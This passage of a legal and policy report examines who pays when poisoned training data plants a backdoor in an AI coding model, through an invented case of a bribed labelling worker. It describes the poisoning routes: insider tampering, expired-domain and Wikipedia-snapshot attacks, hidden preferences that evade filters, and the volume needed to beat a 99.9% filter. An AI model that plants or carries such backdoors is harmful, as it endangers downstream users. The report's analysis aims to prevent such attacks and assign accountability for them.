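Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. If the security hole in the invented case let intruders into a household product, the users' right to compensation would depend on what the intruders did.

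| What happens to the user | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hacked heater injures them | Yes | Personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| The heater burns down their home | Yes | Damage to property |
| The intruders delete private photos for good | Yes | Destruction of data not used for work |
| The intruders delete a freelancer's work files | No | Data used for work |
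| The intruders copy private messages | No | A leak is not destruction, and a breach of privacy is not enough by itself |
| The intruders empty a bank account | No | Purely financial loss |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses its users. The directive does make small property claims easier because, as Januschewsky notes, it removes the old 500-euro deductible.

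These exclusions matter because the most obvious harms from insecure code are stolen data and stolen money. For those losses, people have to rely on other law, such as data-protection rules or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is split over bringing such rules back.

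### Defences and joint liability

If a defective component makes a product defective, the directive makes the manufacturers of both the component and the product liable, provided that the product's manufacturer put the component in or agreed to it. Their liability is joint and several, so a user who has lost €20,000 can claim the full amount from either company. The two companies can decide between themselves how to share the cost, but neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

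An outsider's crime doesn't reduce a company's liability either. The directive gives the example of a third party who exploits a security weakness in a product, as the intruders do in the invented case. This rule makes a European claim much simpler than one in Maryland.

A company can escape liability if it proves one of several defences, and three of them could matter for a backdoor:

- The defect probably didn't exist when the company put the product on the market. This would help a vendor if somebody had tampered with the batch after delivery. It wouldn't help the developer, because a backdoor is already in the model at release even if nobody has used the trigger.
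- The maker of a component can show that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the manufacturer's instructions. A vendor whose data became harmful only in the developer's mixture could try this. The vendor in the invented case couldn't, because nobody instructed it to supply insecure code.
- The state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

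Courts judge the last defence by the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. This is stricter than negligence law, under which a small developer could argue that a reasonable firm of its size would not have used the newest methods.

A particular backdoor may have been discoverable even though no audit can rule out every one. In the invented case, the 300 insecure programs were in the developer's own files, and ordinary security software might have flagged them, so the defence would probably fail. The defence would be much stronger for a hidden preference like those in "Phantom Transfer", which survived every filter even when the defenders knew how the attack worked.

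The defence can also weaken after release. It depends on what people could discover while the manufacturer still controlled the product, and a developer keeps control for as long as it can update the model. If a method for finding a kind of backdoor appears six months after release, a developer that keeps offering the model without using the method may lose the defence. Member states can also abolish the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

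### Whether a dataset is a component or information

A data vendor is liable as the maker of a component only if training data counts as a component. The directive doesn't specify whether it does, and no court seems to have ruled on this.

The definition of a component covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible, raw material or related service" that becomes part of a product. A batch of training examples is an intangible item, and the developer makes the model from it much as a factory makes goods from raw materials. A component apparently doesn't have to be a product in its own right, because a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that condition only for components integrated outside the manufacturer's control. Under the same recital, any manufacturer involved in production should be liable for any defective item it supplied.

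Under another recital, however, information is not a product, which excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and even "the mere source code of software". Coding demonstrations are almost entirely text and source code. The directive makes a special exception for files that control machines such as 3D printers, and the legislators could have written one for training data if they had wanted to. A vendor could also argue that the developer doesn't integrate the data into the model, since the finished model contains weights and not the 50,000 demonstrations.

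In its 2021 *Krone* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt.

The vendor's point about weights is weak, because flour is an ingredient of bread even though the loaf contains no loose flour. The newspaper case also differs, because a reader decides whether to follow advice, while training data changes the software without anyone first judging whether to believe it. The exclusion of information makes most sense for content that people read, so a dataset that a vendor packages and sells is better understood as a component.

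A court could easily reject that argument, though. The exclusion of source code is hard to reconcile with it, and courts use recitals to interpret a directive even though the recitals aren't binding. The directive also defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product, so a vendor could deny being the manufacturer of a component that isn't a product.

The developer's model is software, so the developer is liable if it is defective, however the law classifies the data. The uncertainty over that classification affects only whether injured people can also claim from the vendor.

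### Whether it matters that labelling is a service

Mercor says many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. A vendor that works this way sells people's time and may never deliver a dataset. The directive doesn't apply to services as such, so this vendor would have a better argument against strict liability than one that delivers a finished dataset.

The directive makes an exception for a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The exception could cover a vendor that continuously supplied news to a chatbot, but probably not a labelling vendor, because a labelling vendor finishes its work before the model is released and the model would keep working if the vendor closed.

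Two vendors could therefore provide the same poisoned ratings, and only the one that sent a file might be liable. This would be hard to justify to an injured user, who faced the same danger either way. A court could treat the vendors alike by looking at what the developer ended up with, which in both cases is a set of examples. Or it could treat the developer as the manufacturer of any dataset it had people create on its own platform, since the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who has a product made. Only the developer would then be strictly liable, which seems reasonable if it also wrote the instructions and ran the quality checks.

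### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act doesn't give injured people a right to compensation, but it requires some companies to guard against poisoned data. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as safety components in critical infrastructure, robot-assisted surgery, and software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. A general coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, although a customer could use it to build a system that is.

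| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Makers of high-risk systems | Control how they collect, label and clean data, keep track of its origin, and check it for errors, gaps and bias |
| Article 15(5) | Makers of high-risk systems | Take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning |
| Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, access and help that the supplier will give |
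| Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |

Article 15(5) is the only one of these provisions that mentions data poisoning. Article 25(4) covers firms that supply tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system. This is broad enough to include a labelling vendor, however a court classifies its data under the product liability rules. Most free and open-source suppliers are exempt. Article 55 applies to the most capable foundation models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

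The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already have their own safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), such as medical devices and machinery (National Law Review). The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, as Tech Jack Solutions noted when politicians agreed on the change in May, so the EU has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026.

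A breach of these rules could help an injured person win under the product liability directive. Normally the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that the product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If poisoned data caused a high-risk system to injure someone, and the system's maker had taken no measures against poisoning, the breach of Article 15(5) would probably trigger this presumption. The maker would then have to prove that the system was not defective.

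The presumption will be of little use for the first year, because nobody can breach Article 15(5) before it applies. Article 55 already applies, but it is less clear that its duties count as product safety requirements. They concern large-scale risks to society and the security of the model, and a claimant would have to show that the duties were also meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered.

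The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume a defect. If the case's complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. Without these rules, a person harmed by a backdoor would have to find a trigger that the developer had missed.

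### The invented case, party by party

Suppose the customer's product is an app that controls home heating, and intruders use the security hole to injure one user and steal the bank details of many others. The companies' legal positions would be roughly as follows.

| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and outsider | Liable for deliberate harm, if anyone can find them | Liable under national law, not the directive |
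| Subcontractor | Liable if it was careless and owed users a duty | As for the vendor, but harder to reach |
| Vendor | Strictly liable if data is a product, otherwise only for carelessness | Strictly liable for the injury if the batch is a component |
| Developer | Probably liable for the injury if ordinary tests would have found the holes | Strictly liable for the injury if its model is defective |
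| Customer | Liable for the injury if it failed to test the code | Strictly liable for the injury |

The injured user's simplest claim is against the customer, because the app is the customer's own finished product and contained a weakness that made it unsafe. In the United States, the customer would have to explain why it shipped code from an AI model without running a security scan. In Europe, it would be liable even if it had run one, unless it could prove a defence.

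A claim against the developer needs an extra step because the user was hurt by the app and may never have used the model. In Europe, the user could argue that the model was a defective product and caused the injury through the code it generated. The user might also argue that the code was a component of the app, but the exclusion of source code would make this harder. In the United States, *MacPherson* helps the user because it extends a manufacturer's duty beyond its own buyer. But Cardozo relied on the fact that the buyer would not test the car again, whereas a developer expects programmers to test code. The developer would have a good argument if it had warned its customers to test the code and a routine scan would have found the vulnerability.

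The vendor's liability depends largely on its contract and on where it sold the data. An American court would probably find it easier to impose a duty on a vendor that had promised to protect users from tampering. In Europe, the directive applies only to things that a company has placed on the EU market. A vendor that sold the batch to an American developer, which then trained the model in America, could argue that it never placed the batch on that market. Even if a dataset is a component, this argument could protect many vendors that supply American developers. The user could still claim from the developer, or from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

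The subcontractor can make the same arguments and is one step further from the user. The rule that employers are liable for harm their employees do at work may not help the user, because a worker who takes a bribe to sabotage a batch is acting for himself. The user would probably have to show that the subcontractor supervised the worker carelessly.

The users who lost their bank details are worse off in both systems. The European directive doesn't cover stolen information or money. In an American negligence claim, the users would face the economic loss rule and need a close link with the company they sued. They have one with the customer, whose app they chose and whose terms they accepted, but those terms may limit what they can recover or stop them from suing as a group.

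## Records, contracts and claims between developer and provider

A developer that has compensated injured users will probably want the vendor to reimburse part of that compensation. To recover it, the developer has to prove that the poisoned examples came in the vendor's batch, and it needs a contract or a law that entitles it to payment. Without that proof, it would also be unfair to blame the vendor, because the examples may have come from somewhere else.

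### What a provenance record must hold

A provenance record shows who made each piece of data, when they made it, and what anyone did to it afterwards. If the developer in the invented case has found the trigger and the 300 insecure programs in its training data, investigators need at least five items to trace the programs to their source. Each missing item would leave a different question unanswered.

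| Missing item | What investigators couldn't establish |
|---|---|
| Batch and delivery date | Which vendor sold the programs, if the developer had pooled code from several |
| Worker's ID number | That one person wrote all 300, which might otherwise pass for unrelated mistakes |
| Subcontractor | Which firm employed the worker and should have supervised him |
| Later changes | Whether the worker wrote the security holes, or a reviewer or a formatting program added them |
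| Tamper-evident hash | Whether somebody altered the programs, or the record itself, without logging it |

A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint like those LiteLLM published for its software. Changing one character of a file gives it a completely different hash. To protect a whole record, a company can calculate each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the newest entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and H is the hash function. Anyone who alters an old entry has to recalculate every later hash, and the final hash will no longer match a copy that somebody else holds. The vendor should send the developer the latest hash with each delivery, because a vendor with the only copy could rewrite the record and recalculate all the hashes.

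A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies, including America's NSA (2025), describe two attacks, and a hash can detect only the first. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy expired addresses, sometimes for as little as $60, and replace the content there. Checking the new content against a hash of the original reveals the change. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia pages just before a scheduled snapshot, and could poison up to 6.5% of the site this way. A hash of the snapshot can't reveal these edits because the snapshot already contains them.

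Like the Wikipedia editor, the bribed worker poisoned his examples before anyone calculated a hash, so the hash would not reveal the poisoning. It would still help the developer by ruling out the vendor's most obvious excuse, that someone at the developer tampered with the batch after delivery.

If a model wrote the data, the record should also name the model. IAPS considers this critical for preventing subliminal learning.

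The developer also needs to keep the record for many years. In the EU, an injured person can normally sue for up to ten years after a product reaches the market, and for up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear, according to Product Law Perspective, a legal blog. A developer that deletes a batch of data after training may have to pay damages for a backdoor years later without being able to show where it came from.

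### What researchers and governments propose

Several recent proposals would create parts of such a record. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) is a rough research note about attackers who might secretly make very advanced AI loyal to themselves. Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looks at ordinary security practice. IAPS and the government agencies give more detailed technical advice.

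| Proposal | What data providers should do | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nothing specific | Track all training data in a tamper-proof way, audit the model, and stop anyone swapping it for another |
| IAPS | Nothing specific yet, but researchers should work out how providers can prove their data is intact | Filter data, log every change, record sources, and treat bought data with extra suspicion |
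| Sherman | Have security controls that customers can ask about | Find out who is behind each source and how they vet it |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Hash and sign data, and certify that it contains nothing known to be compromised | Check hashes, keep a signed record that nobody can overwrite, and consider requiring the certificate |

Under what Forethought calls "Plan A", a company takes all three measures in the table. Under "Plan B" the company audits the model and prevents swaps but doesn't track its data, and under "Plan C" it only audits. The author suspects that the leading companies were at Plan C in January 2026, but gives no evidence about any particular company.

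The difference between Plan A and Plan B affects claims against vendors as well as security. A Plan B developer might still have the vendor's batch on file, but only a Plan A developer could show that it had trained on exactly that batch and that no employee had added anything. The author expects most companies to reach Plan A before such attacks become catastrophic, partly because AI will speed up the engineering. That won't help with models trained earlier, because a company can't reliably reconstruct records it didn't keep.

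Even Plan A starts only when data enters the developer's training process. The developer could trace the 300 programs to the vendor's delivery, but would need the vendor's records to find the subcontractor and the worker. IAPS addresses this gap most directly. It suggests that providers could offer auditable chain-of-custody records, like those police keep for evidence, or cryptographic guarantees of origin, but says both need more research.

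IAPS also argues that filters can't make up for poor records. In its example, a filter catches 99.9% of the poison in a training set of 100 trillion tokens. An attacker could still succeed by supplying 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. This is a serious problem for text from the web, where an attacker can post almost as much as they like. It is less serious for bought data, because a bribed worker can't produce a thousand times as many examples to make up for the filter. The same filter would miss an average of 0.3 of his 300 poisoned examples. But no known filter is that accurate against every kind of poison.

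A provenance record also can't show who wrote a poisoned example until somebody has found the example. IAPS lists finding it as an open problem, even when the defender already knows what the backdoor does. It should be manageable in the invented case, because security software can search for insecure code. If thousands of harmless-looking answers had each contributed a little to a hidden preference, investigators would have no particular worker to look for, and the name of the model that wrote the answers would be more useful.

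Sherman points out that the access controls and encryption companies already use to protect data don't stop poisoning. Encryption, for example, protects a poisoned file as well as a clean one. Sherman proposes "Know Your Supplier", modelled on the checks banks make on their customers. If a university's website offers a dataset, the developer should ask whether the university made it or lets anyone upload files. Asking the vendor similar questions would have revealed the subcontractor, though not the bribe.

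The government agencies ask the most of data providers. They want the original data signed, and every later change signed by the person who made it, which would cover most of what the invented case requires. Their proposed certificate is weaker, because a vendor that has never looked for poison can truthfully certify that it knows of none in its data. A developer would learn more from a list of the checks the vendor ran and their results.

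The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and their guidance is not legally binding. CPO Magazine objects that nobody can screen all incoming data at web scale. This is a fair criticism for pretraining data, but a batch of 50,000 coding examples is small enough to screen, hash and sign.

### What companies are known to do

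Little is public about the records that developers and vendors keep. IAPS thinks developers probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate insiders. This is an informed guess, like Forethought's suspicion about Plan C. IAPS also warns that many of the measures it recommends slow down work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

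Records may be better where a vendor's experts work on the developer's own platform, as Mercor says many do. The developer itself can then log every account and every edit, though rented accounts would still be a problem.

The training content summaries required by the EU reveal little about bought data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer has to list private datasets from data brokers and similar firms only if those datasets are already publicly known. It describes the content of the others in general terms. If the developer commissioned people to label data, a short narrative is enough. The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets.

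In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote "N/A" where the template calls for the names of publicly known private datasets. In the general description, it wrote only that it worked with third parties to get data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions third-party partners and human trainers in similarly general terms.

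AIAL gives the Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports only 39 summaries when enforcement began in August. By early December, the group had found 80 and counted 46 models without one. Missing summaries can lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But better compliance wouldn't reveal many labelling vendors, because a summary can fully follow the template without naming any.

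The template requires more detail about model-generated data. Developers have to name any general-purpose model on the market that they used to generate training data, even if another firm did the work for them. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models, which it doesn't name. Naming models could help someone investigating a hidden trait, unless the trait came from a chatbot that a vendor's workers secretly used.

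An injured user will therefore probably need a court order to learn who supplied the data. Secrecy may also keep a vendor at risk of being sued for longer. The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives an injured person three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. If nobody can identify the vendor, the three years may not have started, although the law's ten-year limit still applies.

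### Contract terms that shift the loss

Contracts between the leading AI developers and their labelling vendors are mostly confidential, so it is unclear how they divide the cost of a backdoor. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, which the British law firm Penningtons wrote for companies that buy AI, recommends several terms that would also suit a developer buying data.

A data integrity warranty is a vendor's promise about the state of the data, for example that nobody has tampered with it. If the promise is false, the vendor usually owes damages even if it was careful, so an unqualified warranty works much like strict liability by agreement. A vendor would rather promise only that the data is sound "as far as we know". In the invented case, the vendor didn't know about the bribe, so a warranty worded that way would probably give the developer nothing.

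An indemnity is a promise to reimburse particular losses, often including compensation the other company has to pay to outsiders. The developer should check whether it also covers the developer's own costs. Penningtons notes that companies often have to retrain a poisoned model because they can't simply patch it. An indemnity that covers only outsiders' claims would help compensate injured users but wouldn't cover the retraining.

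A liability cap sets the most that one company can owe the other. Contracts often make an exception for fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, which could lead to a dispute over the bribed worker. The developer would say that someone on the vendor's side had poisoned the data on purpose, and the vendor would reply that the worker had betrayed it too. The developer could avoid this dispute by insisting that the exception cover the vendor's workers and subcontractors as well as its managers.

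Other contract terms reduce the chance of a loss or make it easier to prove who caused it. An audit right lets the developer inspect the vendor's records and procedures, but it achieves little unless the contract also requires the vendor to keep those records. A deadline for reporting security incidents can be more useful than a right to damages, because an early warning may let the developer keep the affected batches out of training.

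These duties bind only the vendor unless it passes them on, because the subcontractor never signed the developer's contract. The vendor has to write the same requirements into its contract with the subcontractor, which has to do the same if it hires another firm. If one contract in the chain omits the requirement to assign each worker a number, the developer may be unable to trace the data any further. Even with matching terms, the developer usually can't enforce the subcontractor's contract unless that contract gives it the right to.

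### Why the injured person can ignore the contract

These terms can't take away an injured user's right to compensation, because the user never agreed to them. Product Law Perspective warns companies that the same is true of claims under the EU directive.

A vendor with a $2 million liability cap could therefore still owe a user far more. If the user sued the vendor directly in Europe and the court held it liable as the maker of a defective component, the cap would be no defence. The user doesn't benefit from the vendor's promises to the developer unless a court treats them as evidence that the vendor owed users a duty of care, as the Maryland court did with Accenture.

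### Recourse and the $20 million award

Recourse is a company's claim against others that share the liability, once it has paid the injured people. Suppose a court awards the injured users in the invented case $20 million and holds the developer and the vendor equally liable. To keep the sums simple, this example leaves out the customer and the subcontractor. Because liability is joint, the users can collect the full amount from the developer, which is easier to find and has more money.

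Suppose the developer and the vendor are each liable for half of a $20 million award, and the developer pays all of it. Without a cap, the developer could recover $10 million from the vendor. But if their contract limits the vendor's total liability to the developer to $2 million, and the limit covers recourse, the developer recovers only $2 million and is left paying $18 million, or 90% of the award.

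| Situation | Developer recovers | Developer is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor can pay, no cap | $10 million | $10 million |
| Vendor can pay, $2 million cap | $2 million | $18 million |
| Vendor is insolvent and pays 10 cents on the dollar, no cap | $1 million | $19 million |
| Vendor is insolvent and pays 10 cents on the dollar, $2 million cap | $0.2 million | $19.8 million |
| Developer can't prove the poison came from the vendor | Nothing | $20 million |

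The result could differ if the users sue the vendor first. The vendor would pay them $20 million and recover half from the developer, so it would bear $10 million, five times its $2 million cap. The cap limits what the developer can claim from the vendor, but it doesn't necessarily require the developer to refund what the vendor pays users above that amount. A well-advised vendor would ask the developer for a separate indemnity to cover the excess.

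A $2 million cap is close to what the batch might have cost, though it is only a tenth of a $20 million award. If each of the 50,000 demonstrations took an hour at $30, the workers earned $1.5 million. A vendor that paid workers two-thirds of its revenue, as Mercor reportedly does, would have charged about $2.25 million and had $750,000 left for other costs and profit. It could hardly accept unlimited liability at that price. The developer could pay more for a higher cap, or accept the low one and spend the savings on its own checks.

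The EU directive gives a company that has paid compensation a right to pursue others that are liable under the directive, but leaves the details to national law. A developer can therefore use this right against a data provider only if the dataset counts as a component. Otherwise, the developer will have to rely on its contract or on another part of national law.

The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree in advance not to seek recourse from that firm if the software proves defective. The rule covers software components, so it may not apply to a dataset, but national law might allow a similar agreement.

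### When the vendor can't or won't pay

An uncapped indemnity from a firm with no money is worth less than a capped one from a firm that can pay. A small subcontractor may have few assets besides its contracts, and it could lose them if news of a backdoor got out. Its owners usually aren't personally liable for its debts, and a worker bribed to plant the backdoor couldn't repay millions of dollars.

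Enforcing a judgment against a foreign vendor may not be worthwhile. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of collecting damages capped at $2 million and would spend $500,000 trying. Its expected gain is only $500,000, so it might reasonably give up. An arbitration clause would improve its chances of collecting, because most countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards under the 1958 New York Convention.

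A developer can protect itself better before it buys the data than after a backdoor appears. It can require the vendor to carry insurance, though it should check that the policy covers deliberate tampering by workers. It can also ask the vendor's parent company to guarantee its debts, or hold back part of the price until it has tested the trained model. Keeping that money is easier than collecting damages, but even the full price of the batch would cover only about a ninth of the $20 million award.

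## How the provider's responsibility compares with the developer's

A contract can leave the developer paying $18 million of a $20 million award, but that split depends on what the two companies negotiated, not on which did more wrong. Hardly anyone has compared a data provider's responsibility for a backdoor with the developer's. But people have argued for decades about responsibility in similar chains of companies behind oil wells, clothes and software, and three positions from those debates also apply to training data.

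| Position | Premises about the facts | Premise about responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The developer answers first | It controls the model and profits from it | Whoever controls and profits from a product answers for its harms before anyone else |
| The provider answers first | The tampering happened on its premises | Whoever was in charge where the wrong happened answers before anyone else |
| Both answer in full | Each neglected a duty of its own | One company's fault doesn't reduce another's |

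A company "answers first" if people should blame it, or claim money from it, before they turn to anyone else.

### The developer answers first

The developer chooses the vendor, how to train on the batch, and whether to release the model, and it could prevent the harm at any of these points. But it doesn't control the worker or his employer, and it can't find poison that no test detects. Its control over the model is a good reason to expect more precautions from it, but not evidence that it neglected any.

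Like outsourcing, profit is a reason to make the developer pay, but it doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong.

In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) defends a modern version of this position. Segal would concentrate liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the party best placed to observe, evaluate and manage the risks of a whole AI system. Signs of such a party include controlling the training data, model architecture and monitoring, and being able to see how the system affects the whole population. Segal is mainly concerned with doctors, drivers and loan officers, who can get the blame for AI systems they don't control.

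In a dispute over bought data, most of these signs point to the developer. Control over the data is divided, because the vendor decides how people make it and the developer decides whether to use it. If all the liability fell on the developer, a vendor that never checked its workers would risk only its reputation and any payment its contract required.

### The provider answers first

In the invented case, the tampering was over before the developer received the batch. The companies that supplied it could trace each example to its writer, and they could have reviewed his work while he was doing it. It seems natural to hold them responsible ahead of the developer, which saw only the finished files.

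If the developer can blame the vendor because the tampering happened there, the vendor can blame the subcontractor that employed the worker for the same reason. Responsibility would then always end up with the last firm in the chain, which usually has the least money and knows the least about what the data is for. And if the vendor's experts work on the developer's own platform, the tampering happens on a system that belongs to the developer.

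The developer may also be at fault. It can open every file it buys, so if it trains on the data without looking, it is responsible for that decision, not the provider. Its position differs from that of a shop that sells a sealed tin of bad food, which can fairly blame the cannery because it couldn't check the food without ruining the tin.

Still, the provider should bear primary responsibility for failures that only it could have prevented. For example, if one of the provider's reviewers reported suspicions about a worker and a manager ignored the warning, the developer had no way of knowing.

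### Both answer in full

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised the common idea that responsibility is a fixed amount, so that more for one party means less for another. Suppose a faulty formatting program, rather than a bribed worker, had put the security holes into the batch, and nobody at the vendor was at fault. A developer that skipped its screening would be just as careless as before. It would be odd if the developer could reduce its blame by discovering that the vendor had been careless too.

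A company can still be less responsible because its own contribution was small or because it couldn't have known about the danger. Both reasons would matter just as much if no one else were at fault.

The premise that both companies neglected a duty is less certain. One of them may have been careful, in which case it isn't at fault. "In full" also has to mean something different for compensation, because users can collect their losses only once. Joint liability makes collecting easier, but the companies still have to divide the cost. This position is therefore right about blame and helpful to injured users, but it doesn't show how much each company should ultimately pay.

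### Many hands and their excuses

With so many companies involved, each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. His later work is mostly about individuals inside large organisations, but his replies to the excuses they make also apply to companies.

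A vendor might argue that its competitors check their workers no better, so the developer would have bought equally risky data elsewhere. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the general excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it worked for one party, it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible.

Another excuse is ignorance, which Thompson accepts only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. To be responsible, a manager need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's act, only that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because people were under pressure to finish quickly. So a developer can't excuse itself by saying it had never heard of the worker.

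Officials also claim they had no choice, when they usually mean they disliked the alternatives. Thompson's example is deep-water drilling, which regulators may have had to allow but could have made safer. A developer may likewise need outside data to compete, but it can test the data before using it.

The 2010 explosion of BP's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico shows that several companies can be at fault for the same disaster without one company's fault excusing another's. The explosion killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. BP's managers had approved riskier pipes than the company's own standards allowed, Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught problems.

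Thompson admits that even after investigators have assigned all the individual blame, the total may seem small compared with the disaster. He proposes putting particular people in charge of fixing weak procedures before anything goes wrong. They should know the organisation well and have no conflicting duties, unlike the American agency that had to both promote drilling and regulate it. At a developer, the team that needs a batch of data for the next release shouldn't decide whether the batch is safe.

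The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem of many hands to computers in 1996. She also described three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applies all four barriers to machine learning. The barrier about bugs is especially relevant to backdoors. No audit can rule out every backdoor, but that doesn't mean the one in a developer's model was unavoidable.

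### Supply chains and social connection

The problem gets harder when the people involved work for separate companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. It is often only a step or two away. In the invented case, the developer can see the vendor and perhaps the subcontractor, while the worker may not know that the developer exists.

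Cobbe and colleagues want to hold each company accountable for what it does and controls, with particular attention to "core" companies on which the others depend. A developer is core to its own model, and it can usually replace a labelling vendor more easily than the vendor can replace a large customer. But they warn against holding the wrong company to account. For example, if a customer has to answer for how a developer trained a model, the developer escapes responsibility. Making the developer alone answer for how a vendor supervised its workers would let the vendor escape responsibility in the same way.

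Cobbe and colleagues describe a horizon beyond which a company cannot see its supply chain, but this is a weaker excuse for a developer than for most companies. A developer that pays for data can insist on learning who makes it, and sometimes prefers secrecy. Outsiders know even less, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have still documented few of the relationships between these companies. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately offer no concrete proposals, but a Jotwell review of their paper notes that the problem of many hands had already prompted calls for strict liability, under which injured users would not have to work out which company was careless.

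The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) studied a similar chain in the clothing industry in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed the orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter used a contractor, the contractor used many small factories, and the factories gave some of the sewing to home workers. A factory owner could truthfully say that the companies above him left him little money to improve working conditions.

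Young contrasts two models of responsibility. Under the "liability model", whoever caused a harm without a good excuse is responsible for it. Under her "social connection model", everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if they aren't to blame. Those with more power to change the process have more responsibility. Young keeps the liability model for people who commit specific wrongs, but she thinks convicting a brutal factory manager doesn't absolve the brands that buy from him.

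Applied to training data, her model would give developers some responsibility for the low prices, short deadlines and secrecy that make careless work more likely. A developer would have this responsibility even if it had done nothing wrong in its own purchases. The model also explains why developers should act together, since one customer may be unable to make a vendor change how it keeps records, but the vendor could hardly refuse if all its large customers asked for the same change.

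Young's social connection model is less useful once a backdoor has hurt someone. She designed it for continuing injustices whose causes nobody can trace to particular people, whereas the hypothetical case involves a bribed worker and a delivery that can be dated. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model leads people to play down culpability, and disputes that it describes a new type of responsibility. The culpability objection is serious here because a developer that had skipped its checks would prefer to talk about shared responsibility. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* considers the model better suited in many ways to outsourcing and subcontracting. That seems right for preventing future backdoors, but injured users still need the liability model.

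### What each company's checks are worth

None of these theories shows how much checking each company should do. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). As *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* quotes him, liability depends on whether

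B < PL

Maria Calles sued Scripto, arguing that it should have made its lighters childproof. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* reports that doing so would have cost $50 million and prevented $200–270 million in harm from fires. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could find the company negligent on these facts, and the parties settled.

Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differed somewhat from the modern economic test, which compares the cost of an *additional* precaution with the harm it would prevent. This focus on the additional precaution matters when two companies can check the same data, because one company's checks leave less for the other to catch.

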